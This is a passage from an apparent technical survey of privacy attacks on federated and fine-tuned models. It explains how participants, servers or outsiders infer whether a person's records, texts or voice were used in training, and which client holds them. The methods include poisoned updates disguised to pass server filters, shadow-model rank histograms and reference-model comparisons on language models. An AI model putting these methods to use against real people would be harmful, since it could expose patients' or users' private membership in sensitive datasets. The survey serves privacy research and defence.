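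The same shortcut may explain some of the best results. If two sites both have young patients and the non-members come from a pool of all ages, an attacker can identify many members from age alone. When the attack ignored age and used only gradient size, the average over successful pairs in the most uneven division fell from 64% to 59%. The 60% in the top row is better evidence of a real leak from the model, since members and non-members there had similar ages.

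Real hospitals have different mixes of patients, so a threshold that works at one may fail at another. An attacker who knew the other site's age distribution could correct for some of this. The study, which had one scan per person, also assumes that the attacker has the same scan that the other site used. A hospital that had scanned Maria itself would have a different image of her, and the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work with that image.

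### Participants who interfere with training

An active participant can provoke a reaction from clients that have the target record. In the method of Nasr and colleagues, the attacker changes its copy of the model to increase the loss on the record x:

W ← W + γ · ∂Lₓ/∂W

Here W is the parameters, Lₓ is the loss on x, and γ is the size of the push. The attacker sends the result to the server as its update, and the server averages it into the shared model. If another client has x in its training data, that client's next local training brings the loss back down; otherwise, the loss stays high. The attacker repeats this in every round. The attack improved the participant's accuracy by three to five percentage points across the experiments.

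Melis and colleagues' attacker interfered more subtly, by training its copy of the gender model to recognise the target's face as well and sending in updates that served both tasks. This made the shared model represent the target more distinctly, so batches with and without the target were easier to tell apart. Melis and colleagues class this attacker as honest-but-curious because it sends correctly formed messages and only chooses their content, but under the definition used here it is an active participant.

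Servers can try to protect a model by discarding updates that look unusual. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to get around such filters. The attacker trains on the target records with wrong labels, which makes the shared model misclassify them unless another client is training on them with the right labels. To disguise the resulting update, the attacker combines it with updates from ordinary, correctly labelled records, chosen so that the combined update differs in direction from the honest updates no more than they differ from one another. Target records that the shared model still classifies correctly are probably in another client's training data.

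In the main experiment, one of ten clients was malicious. On the Texas hospital records with plain averaging, the attack was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the active attack by Nasr and colleagues and 64.3% for an attacker who only watched.

That attacker could see the honest clients' updates, however, which a participant normally can't. Mo and colleagues also tested an attacker that couldn't see them but controlled 10 of 50 clients. It was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for an attacker that only watched. In a hospital federation, controlling a fifth of the clients would require hospitals to collude. With a single malicious client, accuracy fell as the federation grew from 8 clients to 30, because the malicious update made up less of the average.

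The scores are somewhat too high because they come from the best round of each run, which a real attacker would have trouble identifying. Even at 89.7% accuracy, if one candidate in ten was a member and errors were equally common among members and non-members, about half the candidates the attack labeled as members would not be members. Still, the gap between attackers who only watch and those who interfere is much larger than it was in 2019.

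All of these figures except those for the face attack are for single records. The pushing methods should transfer only partly to tracing, because if the attacker raises the loss on a new scan from Maria, training on her old scans may not bring it back down.

### Why a participant can rarely name the client

Suppose a participant has established that Maria's data are in the federation. It usually still can't tell which client has them, because it sees the other clients' updates only in combination. If Δₖ is client k's update and client j is the attacker, then j can compute

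Σ (nₖ/n) · Δₖ over all k other than j = (change in the shared model) − (nⱼ/n) · Δⱼ

In the three-clinic example, the shared parameter moved from 2 to 1.8, a change of −0.2. Clinic C contributed 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3, so it can work out that A and B together contributed +0.1. A, whose weight is 0.1, had raised the parameter by 1.0, and B had left it unchanged. But C would have seen the same result if A had left it unchanged and B, whose weight is 0.3, had raised it by 1/3. The server can distinguish the two cases because it received +1.0 from A and 0 from B.

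Further rounds don't resolve this as long as the same clients take part in all of them. A participant can name the client in a few situations:

- **There are only two clients.** Whatever the attacker didn't contribute came from the other one.
- **A client joins or leaves.** Melis and colleagues had a participant with photographs of the target join at round 250. The attacker's score for that face jumped from about 0 to almost 1 straight afterwards. Anyone who knew who had just joined would know whose photographs they were.
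- **The attacker knows something about the clients.** If a face appears in the data, a social network may show which participant knows that person. If only one hospital in the federation treats children, a child's record must be from there.
- **The clients train in turn.** In some systems, each client trains the model and passes it directly to the next, with no averaging.

In *Information Leaks in Federated Learning*, Pustozerova and Mayer (2020) tested the last case on shopping records. Each client receives a model that has just adapted to the previous client's data. With three clients and 50 classes of shopper, an attack made immediately after one client's turn was right about that client's records about 80% of the time. An attack on the finished model, which tests only whether any client had the record, was right 71% of the time. The two clients on either side of the target could also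 compare the model before and after the target's turn.

A participant might also try to find the source by eavesdropping on network traffic. In *User-Level Membership Inference for Federated Learning in Wireless Network Environment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the attacker is one of five participants on the same Wi-Fi network. The paper assumes that clients announce before training which classes of data they have, such as which handwritten digits, and that the attacker can intercept these announcements. It also assumes that no two clients have the same class.

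The attacker uses the shared model to generate artificial examples of each class and trains a classifier on them. For example, if the classifier labels an image as a 1 and the victim has announced that it has 1s, the attacker attributes the image to the victim. Precision and recall were above 80% when each client had one class, but fell to around 50% when each had five.

This is source inference under very favourable conditions. The test images all came from some client's training data, and the method would just as readily attribute to the victim an image of a 1 that nobody had trained on. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge having no solution for clients with overlapping classes, which is normal among hospitals. They suggest encrypting the announcements, which would remove the information the attack depends on.

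An eavesdropper who can't read the traffic may still see that a phone exchanged a model-sized amount of data with a training server. That would suggest that the phone took part in training, without revealing anything about its data.

An attacker doesn't always need to know which client holds a record, as Melis and colleagues point out. If every hospital in a federation contributes records of addiction patients, learning that Maria's record is among them reveals that she is an addiction patient, whichever hospital it came from. In a federation of thousands of phones, however, learning that somebody has a photograph of her reveals very little unless the attacker also knows whose phone it is on.

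## Attacks that use only the shared model

An outsider, or a participant who only observes, can run the target's data through the shared model and measure how well the model predicts it. Unusually good predictions suggest that the model trained on data from the same person. But some people's writing or handwriting is easy for any model to predict, so the attacker also has to estimate how well the model would have done without that person's data.

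Three attacks make this estimate in different ways. In *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) train shadow models to learn how results for members and non-members differ. Suri and colleagues set a threshold using a few people whose membership they already know. Kandpal and colleagues compare the model with a reference model.

| Attack | Needs from the model | Also needs | Test data | Training |
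|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov | A ranked list of likely words | Text for training shadow models | Reddit comments, TED talks, film dialogue | Central |
| Suri and colleagues | The loss on each item, in one version after every round | A few people with known membership | Handwriting, Shakespeare's plays | Federated and central |
| Kandpal and colleagues | The probability of a whole text | A reference model | Emails, news, Reddit comments | Central |

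The two experiments on centrally trained models grouped their data by person, so they trace people. Their scores apply to a federated model only if averaging the clients' updates preserves what the model has learned about individuals. The handwriting experiment, which compared central and federated training, suggests that it does.

### Ranking a person's words

Song and Shmatikov wanted people to be able to check whether a company had trained a text model on their messages. They assumed that the person could see which words the model considered likely, in order, but not the probabilities. They tested three kinds of model: one predicted the next word of a Reddit comment, one translated TED talks from English to French, and one replied to lines of film dialogue. The attack has five steps:

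1. Collect text by other people and train ten shadow models on part of it.
2. Give the shadow models text from people inside and outside their training data. For each word that a person actually wrote, record its rank in the model's predictions, with 1 for the likeliest word.
3. Sort each person's ranks into bins and count them, which gives one histogram per person.
4. Train a classifier to separate members' histograms from non-members'. It multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results.
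5. Make the same histogram from the attacked model's predictions on the target's text, and let the classifier decide.

In the translation task, for example, the correct French for "I love you" is "Je t'aime". If the model ranks "Je" second and "t'aime" 213th, the ranks 2 and 213 go into the histogram.

The next table shows invented histograms for two people who each wrote 40 words, with a model that knows 5,000 words.

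| Rank of the word | 1–10 | 11–100 | 101–1,000 | 1,001–5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 22 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Non-member | 22 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The model predicts both people's common words equally well, but the last two columns differ. A classifier with a weight of +1 for the third bin, −1 for the fourth and 0 for the others gives the member a score of 5 and the non-member a score of −2.

With models trained on 300 people, the attack classified every member and non-member correctly in all three tasks, so the AUC was 1. The attacker could make unlimited queries and see the model's ranking of the whole vocabulary. The AUC was still at least 0.98 when the shadow models used different training settings from the attacked model.

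The attack weakened as the number of users in the training data grew. With up to 1,000 Reddit users, every measure stayed at 0.95 or higher. With 4,000 users, the AUC was still about 0.9, but precision fell below 0.8 on a test set that was half members. If only one candidate in ten were a member, fewer than a third of the people the attack flagged as members would be members, assuming the same error rates. Performance dropped further with 10,000 users, and Song and Shmatikov did not expect the method to work on models trained on many tens of thousands. The Gboard model described earlier had contributions from 8.5 million devices.

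The attack's success also depends heavily on how much of the ranking the model reveals. The table gives the AUC when the attacker sees only the top of the list.

| Words visible | Reddit | Translation | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 500 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A phone keyboard that offers only three suggestions reveals very little to an outsider, but a participant in the federation has the model itself and can compute the full ranking.

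Text for the shadow models was easy to find. For the Reddit model, Song and Shmatikov used Wikipedia articles, which they divided at random among invented people. With 500 words visible, the AUC was still 0.99.

### Why rare words reveal membership

The Reddit model did not overfit in the usual sense. It predicted 18.4% of words correctly in its training text and 20.6% in new text, so an attacker who looked only at accuracy would have learned nothing. The attack works because accuracy and average loss mostly measure performance on common words.

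The most common fifth of the vocabulary made up 87% of the Reddit text. These words appeared many times in the training data, in comments by many people, and the model gave them almost the same probabilities in training text and new text. Rare words, such as unusual place names, appeared far less often, so each example had more influence on the model's predictions. When the same context came up again, the model gave the rare word a higher probability than it would have without training on that example.

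That change hardly affects accuracy, which counts only the top prediction. When a rare word rises from 3,000th place to 800th, the top prediction is still wrong. Average loss also changes little, because rare words make up a small part of the text. But the word's rank can change greatly, because thousands of unlikely words have tiny, nearly equal probabilities, and a slight increase can lift one word past hundreds of others.

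Song and Shmatikov tested this explanation by switching off randomly chosen units in the network. Accuracy on rare words in the training text fell faster than accuracy on common ones, as expected if the model had memorised the rare words and learned general patterns for the rest. The attack also needed fewer queries when they contained rare words. A single query with the person's rarest words gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, and eight such queries gave a nearly perfect score. The attack worked poorly with fewer than eight queries of randomly chosen text.

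The translation model is weaker evidence for this explanation. It predicted 58.7% of words correctly in training text and 53.5% in new text, so ordinary overfitting probably caused part of its leak. That may be why the attack on it worked fairly well even with one visible word.

In the main tests, the attacker had the exact text used in training. When half of the text was new to the translation model, the attack missed nearly every member. Members still scored above non-members, so the AUC stayed high, but the threshold was far too strict because the classifier had learned from shadow models queried with their exact training text. The same thing happened when Song and Shmatikov translated Reddit comments into Japanese and back before the test. With Google's translations, the AUC was 0.86, but the attack identified only 17% of members. An attacker with fresh samples would need to train the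 classifier on fresh samples as well.

The only federated model in the study used differential privacy, and the attack on it was no better than guessing. This result doesn't show whether the attack would work on a federated model without differential privacy.

### Setting a threshold on the loss

The attacks by Suri and colleagues avoid shadow models altogether. The attacker collects samples of the target's data, such as images (x) with their correct labels (y), and measures the loss ℓ of the shared model on each. In the **loss-threshold attack**, the attacker counts how many samples have a loss of at most λ:

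c = Σ 1[ℓᵣ(x, y) ≤ λ]

The sum covers the target's samples, r is the number of rounds completed, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the losses on four images are 0.05, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.60 and λ is 0.10, then c = 2. The attacker calls the target a member if c is above zero or some higher cut-off. The attacker chooses λ and the cut-off by trying different values on people whose membership is known and keeping the ones that work best.

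The **loss-across-rounds attack** suits a participant, who receives the shared model repeatedly. It adds up the losses on the target's samples after each round i, and counts how often the total falls:

Lᵢ = Σ ℓᵢ(x, y)

c = Σ 1[Lᵢ < Lᵢ₋₁], over rounds i = 1 to r

Suppose one person's totals are 9.0, 6.0, 4.5, 4.7, 3.9 and 3.6, starting with the untrained model. The total falls in four of the five rounds. Another person's totals are 9.0, 6.4, 5.6, 5.9, 5.7 and 6.0, which fall in three rounds. With a cut-off of four, the attacker calls only the first person a member.

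The main experiment used the FEMNIST handwriting images. Suri and colleagues spread the images of 1,750 writers over 16 clients, so that each client had only a few images from any one writer and no image went to more than one client. The clients trained a small image-recognition network together for 100 rounds. The attacker had up to 100 images per person, none of them used in training, and knew whether each of 100 people had other images in the training data.

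The loss-threshold attack classified 82% of people correctly when used against the federated model. Its recall was 0.89, its precision 0.79 and its F1 0.83. Calling everyone a member would give an F1 of 0.67. These figures imply that the attack flagged about a quarter of the non-members as members. If one candidate in ten were a member, a little under 30% of the people it flagged would be members. The attack shows that the model leaks information about people, but being flagged is poor evidence that a particular person's data was used in training.

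The attack was close to guessing when the attacker knew the membership of only one person, but five were enough to make it fairly accurate, and having more than ten made little difference. In the pooled model, which was trained on everyone's images in one place, the attack already worked well after two rounds, before the model had overfitted to individual images. The network apparently learns a person's style before it memorises their particular letters.

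Suri and colleagues also compared three ways of training on the same images:

- **Each client alone.** The risk was lowest, since each model had only a few images per writer.
- **All the images pooled in one place.** The risk was much higher.
- **Federated training.** The risk was about as high as with pooling.

Joining a federation therefore increases the risk to people in the data from anyone who can query the shared model. Keeping the raw images at the clients did not reduce that risk, because the model still learned from all of a person's images combined.

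Watching every round usually made a negligible difference, though the loss-across-rounds attack did slightly better in nearly every round. In early tests on some simulated federations with artificial data, the two attacks' scores had a correlation of about 0.98. Suri and colleagues took this as a sign that there must be better ways to use the rounds. Their count doesn't include how far the loss falls, and early in training it falls for nearly everyone as the model learns to recognise letters. The later method of Chang and colleagues, which measures how quickly the model's confidence rises, benefited much more from using the rounds, though they tested it on single records.

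The count also works best if the target's data contribute to every round, as they did in the handwriting test, where all 16 clients had some of each writer's images. A phone that takes part in only one round would not meet this condition.

The biggest weakness of both attacks is using the raw loss without correcting for people whose handwriting is easy to recognise. The attacks also fail if people's data are too alike. Suri and colleagues repeated the test with a model that predicts the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, treating each role as a person. They trained on 330 roles and held back 330. The attack was right 51% of the time with the exact training text and 50% with fresh text.

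### Comparing the model with a reference

Kandpal and colleagues correct for how predictable each person is. They attack language models that someone has fine-tuned on text from many people. The reference model is usually the model as it was before fine-tuning. For m texts by the target, the score is

T = (1/m) Σ [log p(xᵢ) − log q(xᵢ)]

p(xᵢ) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to text xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the probability from the reference model. Both are products of the probabilities of the individual words, so their logarithms are negative, and a logarithm closer to zero means a better prediction. The attacker calls the target a member if T exceeds a threshold.

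In this invented example, the attacker has three emails from Ana and three from Ben. Ana's emails were in the fine-tuning data and Ben's were not.

| Email | log p (fine-tuned) | log q (reference) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 1 | −40 | −46 | 6 |
| Ana 2 | −55 | −57 | 2 |
| Ana 3 | −70 | −74 | 4 |
| **Ana's average** | **−55** | **−59** | **4** |
| Ben 1 | −20 | −21 | 1 |
| Ben 2 | −31 | −30 | −1 |
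| Ben 3 | −24 | −27 | 3 |
| **Ben's average** | **−25** | **−26** | **1** |

Ben's emails are short and predictable, so an attack based on the fine-tuned model alone would pick Ben. His emails are also predictable under the reference model, so comparing the two models corrects for this. With a threshold of 2.5, the attacker correctly picks Ana. The threshold usually has to be above zero, because fine-tuning on emails makes the model better at predicting emails in general, including those from people who took no part in the training.

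An ideal test would compare many models trained with the target's data against many trained without it, but training that many language models would cost far too much. Kandpal and colleagues therefore ask the easier question of whether the target's texts look more like the output of the fine-tuned model or of the reference model. Statisticians have proved that, for this kind of question, no test with the same false positive rate catches more true cases than one based on the ratio of the texts' probabilities under the two models. The proof doesn't extend to the original question of whether the model was trained on the target's data, because the model may have learned from someone similar, as with Maria's sister.

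Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, on texts from some of the people in each dataset and held out the other people. They set aside a tenth of each person's texts for the attack, so the attacker never had the training texts.

| Dataset | Counted as a person | People | Texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender | 136 | 91,000 | 0.88 |
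| CC News articles | Website | 2,839 | 660,000 | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | Username | 5,194 | 1,002,000 | 0.56 |

Attacks worked best on the emails, partly because each sender made up a larger share of the data and emails contain names and signatures. A single email per sender was enough for an AUC of 0.73.

Even the Enron result looks weaker by stricter measures. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 27.9% of members. If one candidate in ten were a member, 38% of the people it flagged at that rate would be members. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 4.4% of members, apparently 3 of 68 people. The experiment is too small to show how the attack would perform at the lower false positive rates that matter most.

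Making the model ten times larger didn't help the attacker. On the news articles, the AUC was 0.65 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.66 for the smaller one. Attacks on single records usually get better as models grow. The larger model predicted articles from all the websites better, but its advantage on websites in the training data was about the same as the smaller model's. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so this comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

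The leak appeared early in training, as it had in the handwriting experiment. On the news articles, the AUC reached 95% of its final value after 5% of the fine-tuning.

A flaw in the experiments probably made the attack look weaker than it is. GPT-Neo's original training data already contained some of the emails, articles and comments, including texts by people who counted as non-members. The model had therefore already learned something about both members and non-members, which narrows the difference that fine-tuning makes between them.

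The attack needs the probability of a whole text, which many commercial services don't reveal but a participant in a federation can compute from the shared model. If the federation fine-tunes a public language model, every participant also has a good reference model, the one they all started from. A federation that trains from scratch starts with random parameters, which are useless for this purpose, so the attacker has to find or train a reference. Wu and Cao (2025) stress in their survey of record-level attacks, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, that the benefit of a reference depends on how closely it resembles the attacked model. They add that its training data should have little overlap with the attacked model's, which is hard to ensure in practice.

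Later work changes how the attacker combines the scores. A plain average gives a lot of influence to one unusual document, such as a text the person copied from elsewhere. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (2026) describes an earlier attack, RaMIA, that uses trimmed averages, which leave out extreme scores. The paper's own method uses data from sources known not to have taken part, both to combine the scores and to calibrate the result. Such data is easier to get than the few confirmed members that many attackers need. For example, a news publisher checking whether its articles were used could compare them with articles published only after the model was trained, provided that the two sets are similar enough.

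### Recognising a voice

Voices are well suited to attacks with fresh samples because a voice stays much the same from one recording to the next, and many people have recordings of themselves online. Researchers have traced speakers in three kinds of model, all trained or fine-tuned centrally. *SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) attacked systems that recognise who is speaking. *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024) attacked systems that transcribe speech. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked text-to-speech models, which read a text aloud in a given voice.

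| Model | Attacker's recordings of the target | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition | All available, none used in training | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Speech transcription, similar shadow model | One, not used in training | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Speech transcription, different kind of shadow model | One, not used in training | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| Text-to-speech | Three, possibly including training recordings | 0.80 to almost 1 |

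A speaker-recognition system turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves embeddings of the same speaker closer together and those of different speakers further apart. Chen and colleagues expected this to work better for speakers in the training data. Their attacker computes 103 measures of how tightly the target's embeddings cluster and how far they lie from those of other speakers. The attacker then uses a small neural network, trained on a shadow system, to decide from these measures whether the target was in the training data.

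The tests covered five systems on two English datasets and a Mandarin one, each with between about 500 and 1,200 members and as many non-members. With ten recordings per person, none used in training, the attack caught 10.2% of members on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, 92% of accusations would be right even if only one candidate in ten were a member. This is far better than the results of the handwriting and email attacks. The estimate is rough, though, because 0.1% of 1,200 non-members is about one person. When the shadow system differed from the attacked one in design or training data, the attack caught just over 2% of members in the worst case.

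The attacked systems had also overfitted badly. The system on which the attack reached its highest AUC, 0.99, had an error rate of 0.3% on its training recordings and 8.1% on new speakers. A system that was equally accurate on both would give the attacker a much smaller difference to measure.

Teixeira and colleagues were able to trace speakers through transcription models, even though these models aren't designed to identify speakers. Their simplest attack uses the mistakes in the transcript and the model's confidence. A more elaborate version instead uses the loss and how much it changes when the attacker adds noise to the recording. The elaborate version was slightly better when the shadow model had the same design as the attacked model, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.83. With a shadow model of a different design, it fell to 0.65, while the simple version fell only to 0.75. The elaborate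 attack evidently relied on details specific to one kind of model. Participants in a federation know the model's design, so this problem mainly affects outsiders.

For text-to-speech models, Cai and colleagues use a method that needs no shadow model to trace a speaker:

1. Take a recording of the target and its transcript.
2. Ask the model to read the transcript aloud in the voice from the recording. Do this five times for each of three recordings.
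3. Join the generated recordings together, and do the same with the real ones.
4. Use a separate speaker-recognition system to measure how similar the two voices are.
5. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, conclude that the model trained on the target's voice.

Any modern text-to-speech model can copy a voice from a short sample, but it copies voices from its fine-tuning data more closely. An attack that uses this difference to identify whose recordings were in the fine-tuning data had an AUC above 0.80 for all three models tested, and almost 1 for two of them on a set of British dialect recordings.

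Those top scores may exaggerate how well the attack works with recordings that were not used for fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues drew the attacker's recordings at random from everything the member speakers had recorded, including those used for fine-tuning. The dialect speakers averaged about 150 recordings each. If half of the experiment's 50 speakers were members, the 3,000 fine-tuning recordings would be about four fifths of the members' total, so most of the attacker's recordings would also have been used for fine-tuning.

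Speech experiments can also give misleading results if members and non-members come from different sources. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested attacks on single recordings, using models that answer questions about audio. On LibriSpeech, a popular collection of audiobook recordings, an attack reached an AUC of 0.94. But a simple classifier that never used the model reached 0.998 by detecting acoustic differences between the official training and test recordings. On two datasets without such differences, the attacks' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52.

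This doesn't undermine the results for speaker recognition, because Chen and colleagues divided each dataset's speakers into members and non-members themselves. But it suggests that fresh samples may be of little use against large audio models. When Dong and colleagues kept the words but replaced the speaker's voice with a synthetic one, the faint signal they had found disappeared. The models seemed to memorize particular combinations of voice and words, which a new recording of the same person saying something else would not contain.

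### Larger models and federated fine-tuning

Since these attacks on text appeared, LoRA has become a common way to fine-tune models. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, which suits federated learning because clients have much less to send. LoRA can also reduce what the shared model reveals, though results differ on how much, and all the recent tests concern single records and central training.

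*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on GPT-2, using the same news articles for both. Its attack detected 82.6% of training records after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tried fifteen attacks on three language models, five of which used the original model as a reference, and reports an AUC of 0.775 for LoRA even under cautious settings. The two results may be compatible, since an attack can often rank members above non-members and still identify few members with confidence. The models, data and length of training also differed between the papers.

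The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* relies on much the same observation as the rare-word attack of 2019. When the fine-tuned model predicts the next word correctly, the reference model usually gives that word a high probability too, so comparing the two reveals little. The attack therefore concentrates on the words the fine-tuned model gets wrong. It needs no shadow models and runs each text only once through each of the two models, so it takes little compute even when they are large. An attacker could average its scores over a person's texts, as Kandpal and colleagues suggest for any record-level score, but texts outside the training data might give a much weaker signal than the training texts the attack was designed for.

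*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to the question about Maria. It tests a model trained on patients' health records. The attacker gave the model part of a patient's medical history and measured the probability the model assigned to each entry. The probabilities were slightly higher for patients in the training data, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result covers only one model and one fairly simple attack. The attacker also had to know part of the patient's history, and an attack that succeeded with much less information would be far more worrying, according to the study.

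None of these experiments traces a person in a large language model that clients fine-tuned together. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) studies such models, but it tests single records, and its attacker examines the clients' updates, which only the server normally receives.

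## Attacks by a server that sees each client's update

A server that receives each hospital's trained model separately can run a patient's scans through each one before averaging the models, and see which hospital's model predicts the scans unusually well.

Neither secure aggregation nor Google's newer system for Gboard lets the server see each client's update. The attacks best fit a federation of a few hospitals or banks, and most of the experiments have ten clients.

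### Which client holds this record?

*Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) introduced and named the source inference attack. Its example is a group of hospitals that train a model to diagnose COVID-19. Revealing which hospital a record came from could expose the patient to discrimination if that hospital is in a high-risk area.

The server starts with a record that it already knows to be in the training data, and assumes that exactly one client holds it. It then does three things:

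1. Collect the local models that the clients return at the end of a round.
2. Compute the loss of each local model on the record.
3. Name the client whose model has the lowest loss.

An honest-but-curious server can do all of this, so the clients have nothing to notice.

The justification for the rule is Bayesian. With K clients and no other information, each client holds the record with probability λ = 1/K. Hu and colleagues assume that training is partly random and yields a given set of parameters with probability proportional to e^(−L/γ). Here L is the model's total loss on the client's records, and γ controls how random the training is. Under this assumption, the probability that client k holds the record is

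P = σ((ℓ₀ − ℓₖ)/γ + log(λ/(1 − λ)))

where ℓₖ is the loss of client k's model on the record, ℓ₀ is the loss to expect from a model trained without it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. (The full formula averages this over what the other training records might be and who holds them.) If ℓₖ equals ℓ₀, the server has learned nothing and the probability stays at 1/K. The further ℓₖ falls below ℓ₀, the higher the probability.

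The server can't observe ℓ₀ directly, so Hu and colleagues interpret it as the average loss of the other clients' models. In an invented example with four clients and γ = 0.5, the prior probability is 0.25, so the last term in the formula is log(1/3) = −1.10.

| Client | Loss on the record | Average loss of the others | Gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.77 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
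| 3 | 1.1 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

For client 1, the formula gives σ(0.80/0.5 − 1.10) = σ(0.50) = 0.62. The probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 because the server computes each client's probability separately. The server names client 1, which also has the lowest loss.

The attack's weak point is its stand-in for ℓ₀. In the derivation, ℓ₀ is the loss client k's model would have had on the record if it had not trained on it, and this can differ a lot between clients. Suppose client 1 is a children's hospital and the record is a child's. Its model might have a loss of 0.2 on the record whether or not the record was in its training data, and the server would name client 1 as the source either way.

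In the 2021 experiments, the server identified the right client for 75.1% of location records split between two clients, compared with 50% for random guessing. For CIFAR-10 photographs split among five clients, it was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The clients in both tests had fairly similar data.

### What uneven data do to the score

In *Source Inference Attacks*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to ten clients and used a setting called α to vary how evenly the classes were spread among them. At α = 100, all clients have nearly the same mix of classes, while at α = 0.1 a client may have records from only one or two classes. The server tried to identify which client each record came from, using 100 training records per client, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

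The first four rows of the table show how often the server identified the right client when clients made ten passes over their data each round.

| Data | Even split (α = 100) | Uneven (α = 1) | Very uneven (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 classes | 51.1% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Shopping records, 100 classes | 28.2% | 34.8% | 66.2% |
| Artificial data, 10 classes | 18.9% | 28.5% | 51.7% |
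| MNIST handwritten digits, 10 classes | 13.5% | 22.1% | 42.3% |
| *Class mix alone, 10 classes* | *11%* | *27%* | *54%* |
| *Class mix alone, 100 classes* | *12%* | *29%* | *65%* |

The best score in the study was 67.1%, on shopping records distributed very unevenly across clients, with one training pass per round. Hu and colleagues conclude that uneven data make the attack more effective, because a local model trained on few classes overfits to them.

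The last two rows suggest another explanation. They come from a calculation, not an experiment, and give the score of an attacker who never looks at a model. This attacker knows each client's mix of classes and always names the client with the largest proportion of the record's class. Suppose one client has 90% deer and 10% trucks, and another has 20% deer and 80% trucks. If half of the test photographs come from each, the attacker is right (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 85% of the time. For K clients, the expected score is

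(1/K) · Σ over classes c of the largest share that c has at any client

The table's figures assume that the experimenters drew each client's mix independently.

On very uneven data, the real attack did little or no better than this. Its high scores there may mean only that the losses reveal which client has many deer photographs. If so, the server would attribute a new deer photograph to that client even if nobody had trained on it. This still leaks information about the client, but it is poor evidence about a particular record, and a server that already knew which hospital treats children would learn little from it.

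The even split gives the clearest evidence that local models reveal individual records, because the class mix is almost useless to the server there. On CIFAR-10, the server was still right about half the time. The CIFAR-10 models overfitted heavily. In the α = 1 test, the shared model classified 96.3% of training photographs correctly and 70.1% of new ones. On the handwritten digits, where those figures were 99.7% and 99.2%, the attack on evenly split data barely beat guessing.

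More local training usually helped the server. On evenly split CIFAR-10 data, its score rose from 16.6% with one pass per round to 51.1% with ten. On digits split very unevenly, however, it fell from 58.4% to 42.3%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer training also made each model better at the other clients' digits, so the losses differed less. All these scores are somewhat higher than a real attack would achieve, because they come from the best of 20 rounds and a server wouldn't know which round was best.

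Sending something other than parameters only partly protects clients. If they send gradients, the server can apply each gradient to the shared model to obtain that client's local model. In the FedMD method, clients send only their models' predictions on a public dataset. Hu and colleagues had the server train one model per client to imitate those predictions, then compared these models' losses on each record. The attack identified the right client for 40% to 47% of records when the data were very uneven, and for 15% to 21% when they were even. The whole attack took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

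The assumption that exactly one client holds the record also limits the attack. If hospitals A and B both have a copy of Maria's 2021 record, the server will name only one of them. It will also name a hospital for a record that no client trained on, so mistakes in the earlier membership test carry over. If 60% of the records that the server classifies as members are members, and it names the right client for half of those, only 30% of its conclusions are correct.

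### Finding every client that used a person's data

In *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2024) remove both requirements. Any number of clients may have the target's data, including none, and the server needs only fresh samples from the target. The server can therefore use one attack to find out whether the target's data was used and which clients used it. Li and colleagues also propose the attack as a way for a server to check what data its clients use.

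Their attack relies on embeddings, here the numbers that an early layer of the network produces for an input. The server prepares before the federation starts:

1. Train 20 comparison models, all from the starting parameters that the clients will receive. Ten of them learn from some of the target's samples mixed with another person's, and ten learn from two other people's samples.
2. Run the rest of the target's samples through all 20 models and save the embeddings.
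3. Train a binary classifier to tell the embeddings of the first ten models from those of the other ten.
4. After the first round of federated training, run the same samples through each client's returned model and classify the embeddings.
5. Name every client for which at least half of the embeddings look like those of a model trained on the target.

With 40 samples, for example, the server would name a client if the classifier labeled 26 of them "trained on the target", but not if it labeled only 15 that way.

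The attack uses only the first round because averaging spreads the signal to every client. The initial parameters contain no information about anyone's data. After one round, the shared model reflects some of what the clients with the target's data learned, and every client continues training from that model. A client that has never had the target's data may then return a model that looks as if it had been trained on that data.

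This also means the server can't use the attack on a client that joins later, as almost all the phones in the Gboard run did.

Li and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients, five of which had the target's data, so guessing would be right half the time. They averaged the results over 50 targets per dataset. The table gives the figures for the better of their two classifiers on the artificial data.

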